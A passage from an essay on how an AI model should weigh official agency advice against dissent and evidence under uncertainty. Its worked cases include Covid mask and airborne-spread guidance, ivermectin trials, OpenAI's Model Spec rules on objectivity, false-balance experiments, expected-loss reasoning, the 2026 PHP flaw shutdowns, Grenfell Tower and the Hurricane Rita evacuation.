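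The case for airborne spread depended more on data. *A Sanitation Argument for Clean Indoor Air* summarises ten reasons for it that Trisha Greenhalgh and five colleagues, including Tufekci, published in *The Lancet* in April 2021. People in quarantine hotels had caught the virus from guests they never met. It spread much more easily indoors than outdoors, and ventilation reduced the risk. Greenhalgh and her colleagues cited estimates that people without symptoms, who were not coughing or sneezing, accounted for 33% to 59% of transmission. Hospital staff had caught the virus while wearing protection against droplets, and researchers had recovered live virus from the air of rooms with infected occupants.

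Each of these findings is easier to explain if the virus floats in the air. A droplet that falls within two metres cannot reach someone in another hotel room, and it falls just as fast outdoors as indoors. Any one finding might be mistaken, but they came from outbreak investigations, hospitals and laboratories, which are unlikely to share the same error. That makes them more like agencies that did their own work than agencies that copied. The papers that collected the findings are less independent. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang, Prather and colleagues, 2021) shares three authors, including Tufekci, with the *Lancet* article, so an assistant should not count the two papers as separate verdicts.

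Members of WHO's expert group had defended the droplet account in a paper. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, the paper cited little evidence on the point: spread within one family, one hospital case with negative air samples, and one flight on which nobody caught the virus. MacIntyre and Ananda-Rajah (2020), in *Scientific evidence supports aerosol transmission of SARS-COV-2*, objected that the paper disregarded studies that did find virus in the air. They also complained that sceptics kept moving the standard of proof, first denying airborne spread, then asking whether the genetic material found in air was infectious, and then, once researchers had found live virus, asking whether there was enough of it.

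The negative air samples were weak evidence against airborne spread because the virus is hard to capture in a sampler. Suppose an assistant gives airborne spread a 50% chance, and a sampler misses the virus four times in five when it is present. A negative result should lower the assistant's estimate only to about 44%. An assistant could have caught the common error of treating a failure to find something as proof that it isn't there.

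Still, much of the evidence in the *Lancet* article had accumulated during the preceding year, so an assistant weighing the question in March 2020 would have had much less evidence. It could reasonably have called "NOT airborne" overconfident, but it could not have confidently said that the virus was airborne.

### Who decides that an assistant has said something false

A developer that lets its assistant contradict agencies needs a way to check whether the contradictions are sound. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. Evaluators would first judge how likely a statement is to be false, using everything known by the time of the evaluation. They would then ask whether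 a system could have known this when it made the statement, perhaps by comparing the statement with what other systems said in the same situation. An assistant that gave a reasonable answer on the evidence of March 2020 would not be negligent if a trial later proved it wrong.

Evans and colleagues use airborne spread as an example of a claim that is hard to verify. They suggest that a car manufacturer reporting fuel consumption could more easily meet such a standard than a public health agency using AI to tell people in mid-2020 that Covid-19 was airborne. Evaluators who simply adopted WHO's position at the time would have penalised a claim that WHO later accepted.

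Evans and colleagues would leave the decision to evaluators rather than to any existing authority. The evaluators might be a panel of experts, a dispersed community like Wikipedia's editors, or a prediction market, in which people bet on the answer. They would treat many of their judgements as provisional and base them on evidence instead of precedent. The main danger is political capture, in which a government or another interest takes control of the evaluators and uses them for censorship or propaganda. Having several evaluating bodies makes it harder for anyone to control them all, but it also gives an interested party more chances to capture one.

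As a further safeguard, an assistant could be allowed to express almost any view as long as it was suitably tentative. Evans and colleagues see it as a warning sign if an assistant is forbidden to express an opinion even with caveats. They add that the rules might require an assistant to state the consensus whenever its own view differs. On 30 March, an assistant following this advice could have told the shopper the CDC's position first, then its own contrary conclusion, and then that the evidence was thin.

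An assistant can give a probability without being tentative. If it says it has considered everything and the chance is exactly 66%, it implies that there is no point in looking further, whereas "about two in three, but on little evidence" invites the user to check. The user can also question the assistant, for example by asking whether a day's research would be likely to change their mind. But if caveats are overdone, users may learn to skip them as they skip terms of service.

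### Dissenters who were wrong

People remember Tufekci and Greenhalgh because they turned out to be largely right. The record of famous dissenters would therefore look excellent, but an assistant during an emergency has to choose among all the dissenters, most of whom will be forgotten.

Yudkowsky raises a version of this objection himself. He notes that governments will try only his most mainstream proposals, so to a sceptic, a success for one of them is "the unfairest test imaginable". He also admits that he endorsed a theory of obesity he later thought badly wrong, and that he lost a bet about the speed of AI progress.

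Yudkowsky's main example has not held up well either. He wrote that Japan's economy had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3% immediately after the central bank began creating much more money. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found from official figures that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the Great Recession. Output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend. Barnett does not think that the bank was wrong to create more money, but the growth figures that Yudkowsky presented as confirmation of his judgement did not confirm it.

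Ivermectin is a harder case for this view because the published evidence was misleading. Pierre Kory, an American intensive-care doctor, had already disagreed with official advice once and been right. In May 2020 he urged a Senate committee to support corticosteroids for severely ill Covid-19 patients, when WHO advised against their routine use. The next month RECOVERY, a large British trial, found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. In December Kory told the same committee that ivermectin, a cheap treatment for parasites, was effectively a miracle drug against Covid-19.

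An assistant reading the literature in June 2021 would have found apparent support for this. *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection* (Bryant et al., 2021) pooled 15 trials and estimated that the drug reduced deaths by 62%. In July, a preprint server withdrew one of those trials, an Egyptian study, after a student found signs that its data were not genuine. Larger trials then found no such benefit. In the TOGETHER trial of 1,358 outpatients in Brazil, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2022, 14.7% of those who took ivermectin needed hospital care or prolonged emergency observation, compared with 16.3% of those who took a placebo. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. WHO had advised doctors in March 2021 to use the drug only in trials, and a user who followed that advice would have done better than one who followed Kory.

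Defenders can reply that an assistant can weigh the evidence without siding with dissenters. The 15 trials were mostly small and varied in quality, and several reviews that relied on the same Egyptian data were no more independent than agencies that copied one another. A careful assistant would have said that the drug was unproven and that a large trial was needed, which was close to WHO's position. It would also have given only modest weight to Kory having been right about steroids, since one correct dissent is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Deference also has a drawback here, because an assistant that only repeated WHO would have discouraged steroids until the guidance changed.

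This reply assumes that the assistant would have been careful. In hindsight it is easy to describe how a good judge would have discounted the ivermectin trials, and to see that Tufekci was right. A fair comparison would be to list disputes before anyone knows the answers, then score the assistant and the agency on all of them. This view depends more on how well models do on such tests than on any single case.

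### When suspicion explains everything

A suspicious reader could misuse the worked example to dismiss anything an agency says. Such a reader would never learn anything from an agency, because they would assume it was protecting supplies when it said that masks do not help and trying to look decisive when it said that they do.

Probability limits how far the assistant can discount an agency's statements because of its motives. If the agency would say "masks do not help" 80% of the time when masks do help, then it can say "masks help" at most 20% of the time in that case. The assistant has to choose these figures before it hears the statement, and a motive to deny that masks help makes a denial weaker evidence but an admission stronger evidence. The assistant may conclude that the agency's statements are unrelated to the truth and ignore them all, but it cannot count both answers as support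 for what it already thought.

The statement also changes how likely the motive seems. In the third row of the table, the assistant starts out thinking the agency is equally likely to be protecting supplies or only reporting the evidence. After hearing "masks do not help", it should raise the chance that the agency is protecting supplies to 71%. An assistant that started out 95% sure that masks help would raise that chance to 85%, and its confidence that masks help would fall only to 90%. Both calculations are correct, but the surer the assistant is at the start, the more it will take disagreement as a sign of bad faith, and it may then discount what the agency says about other things.

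The best protection is to look for evidence of the motive that does not depend on the disputed claim. There was plenty of it for masks, since the Surgeon General mentioned the needs of health workers in the same post. The idea that worry about respirator supplies influenced WHO's statements on airborne spread is conjecture, so the assistant should discount those statements much less. The assistant should apply the same test to dissenters, who may be selling a remedy or building an audience.

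In *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky tells readers to adjust their instincts so that they don't dismiss every chance of beating the experts or distrust every expert with imperfect incentives. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he adds that people who try to correct for too much modesty, or too little, are "liable to overcorrect". A person who overcorrects mostly misleads themselves, but an assistant trained to be too suspicious passes that suspicion on to every user who asks about official advice.

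## The case for setting out the disagreement and leaving the decision to the user

On the third view, the assistant should tell the shopper what the CDC advises, when that advice last changed, who disagrees and why, and how sure anyone can be, then let the shopper decide. The assistant may say which side the evidence favors, but it should not press its own conclusion.

One reason to leave the decision to the shopper is that the question is only partly about evidence. Two people could agree that a scarf has a 60% chance of helping and still choose differently, because one lives with an elderly parent and the other lives alone and struggles to breathe through cloth. The assistant usually doesn't know these circumstances. Reasons also stay useful longer than a verdict. A shopper who has heard that researchers suspect spread by people without symptoms can make sense of the CDC's change of advice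 on 3 April, while one who has heard only "not recommended" may feel misled.

The other reason is that the assistant may not be a trustworthy judge. A single company trains it, and that company has commercial interests and a government that can pressure it. Giving people reasons also makes them less likely to all make the same mistake, because they will weigh the reasons differently and some will act well even when the model favors the wrong answer. This protection is only partial, since they have all read the same summary.

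### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, is the most detailed published version of this view. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy.

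OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's wider reluctance to act as a judge. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument is about values, so it applies less directly to factual questions such as whether a mask stops a virus.

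Under the 2025 rules, the assistant should generally give context on a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. On a factual question, it should give "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several perspectives, it should present the best arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI also warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, so an assistant following these rules would say that the Earth is round rather than leave the user to decide.

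Under a separate rule, the assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when it is less sure or when a wrong answer could do serious harm. OpenAI lists outdated information as one cause of uncertainty. The rule clearly applies to the shopper, who would leave their scarf at home if certain it was useless, but could reasonably wear it if they thought it might help, since wearing it is little trouble.

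By default, the assistant should express uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This sounds natural but loses information. One reader may take "I think" to mean 55% and another 90%, and nobody can check an assistant's calibration if it is never more exact than that. Separate experiments have studied how people react to being told about uncertainty at all.

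OpenAI then ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Hedging therefore lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one. How sure the assistant must be before it drops the hedge depends on how far apart the outcomes are. The ranking doesn't specify this, so it depends on how a developer turns the ranking into rewards. The ranking is also in some tension with the view that OpenAI's other rules support. An answer that sets out both sides is a hedged right answer if it leans towards the correct one, but is closer to no answer if it doesn't lean. By this ranking, an assistant that is more likely right than wrong will often do better to lean.

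Most of these rules are defaults. Only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override the rule on objectivity, while context alone can override the one on uncertainty. A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model can therefore tell it to argue for one side. In OpenAI's example, a developer instructs the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A pharmacy could likewise make its chatbot one-sided about masks. For ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the instructions it inserts into conversations. This partly addresses the worry about a single company's power, but a company can also bias a model through training.

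### Two answers to the shopper

"Reliable sources" and "strongest scientific support" usually point the same way, because a good agency bases its advice on the best evidence. When an agency lags, they can come apart, and in its rule on objectivity OpenAI does not rank agencies against studies. An assistant that took "reliable sources" as its guide might have answered the shopper on 30 March 2020 like this:

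> Neither the CDC nor WHO recommends that healthy people wear masks in public, and the CDC has held this position since at least February. Officials also want to keep medical masks for health workers. Some researchers disagree, because people may be able to spread the virus before they feel ill, and a homemade covering might catch some of what they breathe out. The agencies have not accepted this argument so far. Their advice could change, and you can decide for yourself whether to wear a mask.

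One that took "strongest scientific support" as its guide might have written this:

> The choice is yours, but I think a homemade face covering is worth wearing in the shop, even though the evidence is thin. Early reports suggest people can spread the virus before they feel ill, so you could infect others without knowing it. Nobody has tested how well a scarf prevents that. The CDC has advised healthy people against masks since at least February. Officials want to keep medical masks for health workers, but a scarf doesn't use those up.

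The two answers contain nearly the same facts. Both give the date of the advice, explain the disagreement, express uncertainty without a percentage and leave the decision to the shopper. Yet many people who read the first would probably go out with their faces uncovered, and many who read the second would look for a scarf. When the CDC changed its advice four days later, the first assistant would have had to reverse its opening sentence, while the second would only have had to update what it said about the CDC.

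An assistant that leaves the decision to the user still exercises judgement, because it chooses what comes first and how much room each side gets. OpenAI's definition of steering includes selective emphasis. The rule on proportion does not settle how much room to give, because how widely a view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it are different measures. Suppose that nine in ten health agencies advise healthy people against masks, but that a fair reading of the studies gives a 60% chance that masks help. In a 200-word answer, the case for masks would get 20 words if the assistant went by acceptance and 120 if it went by evidence. Splitting the difference would give it 70 words, but that choice would be arbitrary.

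Acceptance among agencies is also weak evidence when most of them are repeating one committee. An assistant could report acceptance and direct evidence separately, saying that most agencies advise against masks, that few of them seem to have studied the question themselves, and that the direct evidence is weak but favors masks. This takes one sentence and does not require the assistant to decide who is right.

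### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in 2026. In August it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The clarification about premises would matter if a user wrote, "Since masks don't work, what else can I do?" The assistant should not simply build on a premise that the evidence leaves open.

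The revision of 29 October went further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where their instructions run out, and organises the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the August one, notes that the revision dropped the heading "Seek the truth together", which had covered the rules on objectivity and uncertainty.

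The main commitments remained after the heading was gone. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model should still approach questions objectively, though it may take a side when asked. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), honesty still includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

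OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and a preference for "I think" over "70%" could easily count as style. In its comparison, 日本時事新聞 doesn't mention that preference, the five-step ranking or the rule on proportional attention, so it is safest to cite all three as rules of the 2025 version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judges the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

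In a new passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help a person reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are about to make a mistake and then let them make it.

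This warning is about what people want, not whether masks work. An assistant that tells the shopper "masks probably help" hasn't made the decision for them. It would be doing so if it left out the CDC's advice to get the shopper to wear a mask, or left out the dissent to protect hospital supplies. The 2026 Spec therefore supports leaving the decision to the user much more clearly than it supports keeping quiet about which way the evidence points.

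OpenAI also added a principle that GPT's judgement can be wrong even when GPT is confident, and that this judgement does not override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing GPT. 日本時事新聞 describes this as part of a rule on letting humans monitor, correct and shut down the model. That a confident model may be mistaken is a good reason to show users the other side, although the principle does not require GPT to defer to health agencies.

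All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they do not fully comply. In its own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 for compliance.

### False balance

Journalists have long reported both sides of a dispute, and researchers have studied what happens when one side has much weaker support. When a report gives a fringe view as much room as a well-supported one, readers conclude that experts are split. This problem is usually called false balance.

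In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism–vaccine controversy on vaccine safety perceptions and behavioral intentions*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 320 undergraduates to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims for it, one gave only claims against it, and one had nothing to do with health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, more likely to think that experts were unsure, and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. A balanced article can have these effects even if every sentence in it is true.

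Readers may misjudge how far experts agree even when told how many take each side. In the experiments in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Derek Koehler, 2016), all participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which the panel largely agreed from issues on which it was split. Where the panel largely agreed, they were also less likely to think the agreement strong enough to guide government policy.

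Telling readers where the evidence lies seems to work better than telling them only that there are two sides. Clarke, Dixon and colleagues (2015) found in *Including "Evidentiary Balance" in News Media Coverage of Vaccine Risk* that such statements made readers more certain that vaccines do not cause autism, because fewer of them thought scientists were divided. In three experiments on climate change, reported in *When fairness is flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that presenting the two sides as equals lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and that a statement about the weight of evidence reduced this effect.

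Defenders of the third view can point out that OpenAI's rules on proportion and false neutrality already call for this remedy. Koehler's result suggests applying them strictly. An assistant that quotes one vivid dissenter and then mentions that 95% of specialists disagree may leave much the same impression as one that omits the figure. The assistant would do better to describe the dissent in a clause and give the fuller argument only to users who ask.

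These experiments used questions on which the weight of evidence was well established, so the researchers knew what a correct statement of it would be. In an emergency, the weight of evidence is often itself in dispute. An assistant that estimated it in the spring of 2020 by counting health agencies would have told people that hardly anyone thought the virus was airborne. The statement would have influenced readers as intended, but it would have made them more confident in a mistake. A statement about the weight of evidence is only as good as the assessment behind it, so an assistant on the third view needs much of the skill that the second view demands. An assistant without that skill can at least tell users what it counted.

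Choosing which dissenters to mention raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's 2025 rule favours significant views "particularly those supported by reliable sources". If "reliable sources" means agencies, the rule would have excluded early advocates of masks as well as people with baseless theories. If it means published research, an assistant in June 2021 would have had to present ivermectin as a serious treatment option, and could have limited the harm only by explaining how weak the trials were.

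### Ten minutes to act

Suppose a wildfire is approaching a village. The fire service's last notice tells residents to get ready but not to leave, and neighbours are posting that the fire has already crossed the ridge. A resident asks an assistant whether to go. The drive out takes eight minutes and the road will be cut off in ten, so the resident has to leave within two minutes. A thorough account of the notice, its date, the neighbours' reports and the reasons to doubt each might run to 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The chance to leave would pass before the resident had finished reading and made a decision.

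The third view also leaves the decision to the resident, who has the least time and often the least knowledge to weigh the sources. Overruling a usually accurate agency helps only people who are good at spotting its mistakes. Setting out the arguments may help residents spot them, but few people will manage that in ten minutes while packing a car.

One reply is that the account can be short. OpenAI's test for mentioning uncertainty is whether it should change what the person does, and the same test helps decide what to leave out. The resident needs to know that the notice is two hours old and that the road may close, but not how the fire started or why two agencies use different maps. Sixty words take 15 seconds to read, and the rest can follow for anyone who has time. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's October 2026 version also has the model avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

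Another reply is that people can choose to hand the decision over. If the resident writes "just tell me what to do", respecting their judgement means answering. In the 2025 version, the example response to a user who insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate is to flip an imaginary coin, which is harmless when the topic is politics but useless in a fire. The 2026 version fits this case better because it allows the model to take a side when asked.

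However, frightened people do not always think to ask in those words, and a 60-word answer has to put one source first. Many residents will stay if it opens with the fire service's notice, and many will leave if it opens with the neighbours' reports. The less time people have, the more they will rely on the first line, and the less it matters that the assistant has left the decision to them.

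## The case for advising on what to do without settling who is right

The villager with two minutes to decide whether to drive out has no time to work out whether the fire service or the neighbours are right about the ridge. On the fourth view, the assistant can say "leave now" without settling that question, if leaving is the better choice even on the fire service's more hopeful account.

### The expected-loss rule

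The rule behind this view is to choose the option with the lower expected loss. Suppose that leaving home means a loss of 1 unit whether or not the fire comes, for the fuel and a bad night in a sports hall. Staying means a loss of 100 units if the fire comes and none if it doesn't. If the chance of fire is p, the expected loss from staying is 100p, so leaving is better once p exceeds 1%. In general, the threshold is the loss from taking the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

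Suppose the fire service thinks there is a 5% chance that the fire will reach the village, and the neighbours think it is 60%. Both estimates are far above the 1% threshold, so both sides should want the villager to leave. Their dispute would affect the advice only if one estimate fell below the threshold. If the fire service had said 0.5%, for example, the assistant would have to weigh the evidence and decide whom to believe.

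The assistant also needs a rough idea of how much harm each choice could do, which differs between people. If leaving means moving a bedridden parent, the harm of leaving might be 30 units, which raises the threshold to 30%. The assistant usually won't know about the parent, so it should either ask or say what would change its advice.

Sometimes waiting is better than either choice. Suppose the chance of fire is 5% and the fire service will give a definite answer in 20 minutes. A villager who waits will probably not have to leave at all, but may be trapped if the fire arrives first. Because being trapped is so much worse than leaving, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of being trapped in those 20 minutes is below about 1%.

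A low threshold also means many false alarms. A villager who leaves whenever the chance of fire is 2% will come home to an undamaged house 49 times out of 50. Leaving is still the right choice under the rule each time, but the villager may start ignoring the warnings after several false alarms. It helps if the assistant says at the outset that the fire will probably not come.

### The precautionary case for masks

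Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues made this kind of argument in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, published in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in April 2020. They accepted that the evidence on masks was "sparse and contested", but Covid-19 was a serious illness with no known treatment or vaccine, and deaths were rising steeply. They concluded that governments should encourage people to wear masks because there was "little to lose and potentially something to gain". They called this the precautionary principle.

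The journal's editorial, *Covid-19: should the public wear face masks?*, noted that authorities still disagreed about whether the public should wear masks. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's summary, it supported Greenhalgh and her co-authors on the grounds that indirect evidence of benefit and a low risk of harm outweighed the lack of direct evidence.

Suppose wearing a cloth mask causes 1 unit of trouble and, if it works, prevents 20 units of illness. Wearing one is then worthwhile if the chance that it works is above 5%. A sceptic who puts that chance at 20% and an enthusiast who puts it at 80% should therefore both advise wearing one.

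In a reply on the journal's website, *Re: Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, one reader objected that the principle would justify too many precautions. Moscow's mayor had ordered people to wear gloves as well as masks, and the principle, applied consistently, would require recommending gloves too. The reader warned that systematic precaution could do more harm than the problems it was meant to prevent. This is a good objection to a principle without numbers, but the expected-loss rule can distinguish masks from gloves. Gloved hands can carry a virus to the face much as bare hands do, so gloves may well fall below the threshold. However, people who are guessing at the numbers can easily guess high enough to justify whatever precaution they already favour.

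Greenhalgh and her co-authors reasoned about masks somewhat as people do about parachutes, which nobody needs a trial to recommend. Robling (2020), in *Variable uptake of face masks could reinforce health inequalities*, replied that even parachutes need quality control and trained users. If some groups take up masks less than others, a policy that helps on average may widen the health gap between them. An assistant can do a little about this by explaining how to make and wear a covering instead of only recommending one.

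The calculation above also assumed that a mask can at worst do nothing. Suppose instead that mask wearers stand closer to people, and that this does 10 units of harm if the mask fails to stop the virus. The threshold then rises from 5% to about 37%, and the sceptic and the enthusiast no longer agree on what to do. An assistant can give advice without settling a dispute only if the precaution is unlikely to backfire. Patient Safety Learning's *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* records that Greenhalgh answered the critics in a follow-up paper.

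### Websites taken offline in October 2026

In October 2026, people who run websites had to act on a threat that experts were still arguing about. Researchers using advanced AI tools had found two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, that could let an attacker take over a server. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had planned to announce the flaws later that month. Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) reports that details leaked on social media on 20 October, so the foundation rushed out a fix the next day.

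Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations that could not fix their systems immediately to consider taking them offline (*Critical security issue affecting PHP*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took down a number of systems "as a precautionary measure". It had finished its maintenance by 00:30 UTC on 22 October (EconoTimes, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*, 2026). Several BBC programme pages also went down. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) included the BBC outage in the rush to protect services, although the BBC had not yet confirmed that PHP was the reason. A British minister said that 32 government services were offline, mainly as a precaution (Xinhua, *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat*, 2026).

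At that point nobody had reported a successful mass attack, though attackers were already trying. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and a surge to shortly after the fix. Amazon's cloud business said that attackers were widely exploiting the flaws. By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, but the confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. One security company had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

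Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in that article, distinguished three situations: many attempted attacks, an attack that works on one server, and an attack that works almost everywhere. He said the distinction mattered for understanding the threat, "but it does not change the response," which was to install the fix. An assistant could have given the same advice on any day that week without knowing which reports were accurate.

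Deciding whether to go offline was harder than deciding whether to install the fix, because closing does much more harm to some sites than to others. A hobby site loses almost nothing by closing for an evening. The Dutch government took down DigiD, the login that people use for public services, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) asks whether the Netherlands had accepted unnecessary disruption. If a break-in would do 200 units of damage, a site that loses 1 unit by closing should close at a 0.5% risk, but one that loses 20 should wait until the risk reaches 10%. The Dutch cyber security agency also took its own website offline, so an assistant looking there for guidance would have found none.

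Opinions still differed weeks later. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted, while Ferreira's (2026) headline on the flaws' history described an exploit that "ravages servers". Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. We can't answer that from the lack of a mass attack, because the fixes and closures may have prevented one. Even if they didn't, a sensible precaution against a 10% risk will look needless nine times out of ten, so judging it by the result would be outcome bias.

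### The Grenfell Tower fire

Just before 1am on 14 June 2017, a resident of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, reported a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen. The standard advice for such blocks was that residents should "stay put" unless fire or smoke affected their own flat. The walls, floors and doors around each flat are supposed to contain a fire until firefighters put it out. Someone who leaves may meet smoke on the stairs and get in the firefighters' way.

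The expected-loss rule supports this advice for ordinary fires. Suppose that if the fire is confined to one flat, a resident of another flat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying by staying and a 1 in 1,000 chance by leaving. If it spreads through the building, suppose the chances are 1 in 4 for staying and 1 in 20 for leaving. Staying is then safer on average as long as fewer than about 1 in 220 fires spread. Once a resident knows the fire has spread, staying is five times as dangerous as leaving.

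At Grenfell Tower, the fire broke out of the kitchen within minutes and climbed the combustible cladding. It reached the 23rd floor within 30 minutes, according to Good Morning America's *Inquiry finds that 'stay put' strategy failed in deadly London tower blaze*, which draws on evidence from Barbara Lane, a fire engineer appointed by the public inquiry. The fire brigade declared a major incident at 2.06am but kept telling residents to stay put until 2.47am. Lane concluded that the stay-put strategy had failed almost 90 minutes earlier, according to Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*. Of the 297 people FireRescue1 counted in the tower, 72 died and 225 got out.

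Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, published his first report in October 2019. He found that the brigade should have withdrawn the advice between 1.30am and 1.50am (Apps, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*). By 1.50am it was, or should have been, obvious that only a supervised mass evacuation would keep deaths to a minimum, and evacuating by then would probably have saved "many more lives" (Inside Housing's report on the findings). He wrote that the best part of an hour was "lost" (ITV News, *Grenfell fire*, 2019).

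Moore-Bick attributed the delay partly to the brigade's belief in stay put, which had become an "article of faith". Firefighters were reluctant to believe that a building could fail to meet the regulations. National guidance called for a contingency plan in case stay put became untenable, but the brigade had none for evacuating the tower. It had changed some of its procedures for advising residents after fighting a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London block, in which six people died.

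Lane said she did not mean to imply that ending the advice was an easy decision. The Fire Brigades Union called the verdict on the brigade very harsh, and complained that firefighters had faced severe criticism before the people responsible for the underlying failures had faced serious cross-examination. But the Grenfell Tower Inquiry divided the night into periods and asked what people knew, or should have known, at the end of each, so the criticism doesn't rest only on hindsight.

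In the first few minutes, an assistant could properly have given a caller the official advice, along with the assumption behind it. It could have told them to ring the emergency number, to stay put if the fire was in another flat and there was no smoke or heat in their own, and to report back at once if they saw flames outside.

By about 1.30am, a caller who saw fire climbing the building knew the assumption had failed. The assistant could have said, "Stay-put advice is for fires that stay in one flat, and this one has spread. If you can reach the stairs and breathe there, go down now and tell 999 you're leaving." The condition about the stairs is essential because the assistant can't see them. A caller who opened the door to thick black smoke might have had to shut it, block the gaps and tell 999 exactly where they were.

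In the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's view, the advice to stay put should have ended by 1.50am, but it remained in place until 2.47am. An assistant that only repeated official guidance would have gone on telling people to stay in their flats for those 57 minutes. It could have done better without expertise in fire engineering if it had known the reason for the rule and had a description of what was happening. Some callers could have described the fire better than others. According to the inquiry, the flames did not reach the south face until 2.23am, so someone on that side might have seen little sign of danger at 2am. An assistant that could also read posts from people in the street would have known more than that caller did.

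After 2.47am, the assistant would have needed to pass on the new instruction to leave quickly. If it had relied on an hour-old page, it would still have been telling residents to stay. Lane found it unclear how residents learned of the change, since the building had no fire alarm panel from which to warn them.

But an assistant could not have supervised an evacuation. If it had told every resident to leave at the same moment, they might have blocked the tower's only staircase for one another and for the firefighters coming up.

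### When everyone receives the same advice

The main objection to the fourth view is that the expected-loss rule gives the best action for one person while taking everyone else's behaviour as fixed. An assistant that gives a million people that advice changes their behaviour all at once.

In September 2005, Hurricane Rita approached the Texas coast less than a month after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans. People living well inland, even north of Houston, also evacuated, and residents of low-lying Galveston got stuck behind them, according to Public Health Watch (2026). Cars ran out of fuel in the heat. Officials took more than a day to open the inbound lanes of two motorways to outbound traffic because they first had to barricade over 100 ramps, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*. A bus carrying 38 people from a nursing home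 was in its 15th hour on the road when it caught fire, killing 23, according to The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations*.

Public Health Watch counts 107 deaths in the evacuation and six Texans killed by the storm. The state linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before it reached Texas, while the National Weather Service recorded 49 heat deaths connected with the evacuation, some of them after the storm had arrived. On any of these counts, the evacuation killed far more Texans than the wind and water did. Galveston may still have been right to evacuate, because Rita came ashore near the Louisiana border but could have hit the city.

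Crowding changes the worked example by increasing the loss from leaving. If heat, breakdowns and the risk of being caught by the storm in a car on a jammed road raise that loss from 1 unit to 10, the threshold for leaving rises from 1% to 10%. Suppose there are 1,000 households on the coast, each with a 50% chance of a hit that would cause a loss of 100 units, and 9,000 inland, each with a 2% chance. On an empty road every household should leave, because even 2% is above the 1% threshold. The table shows the total losses if they do, and if they don't.

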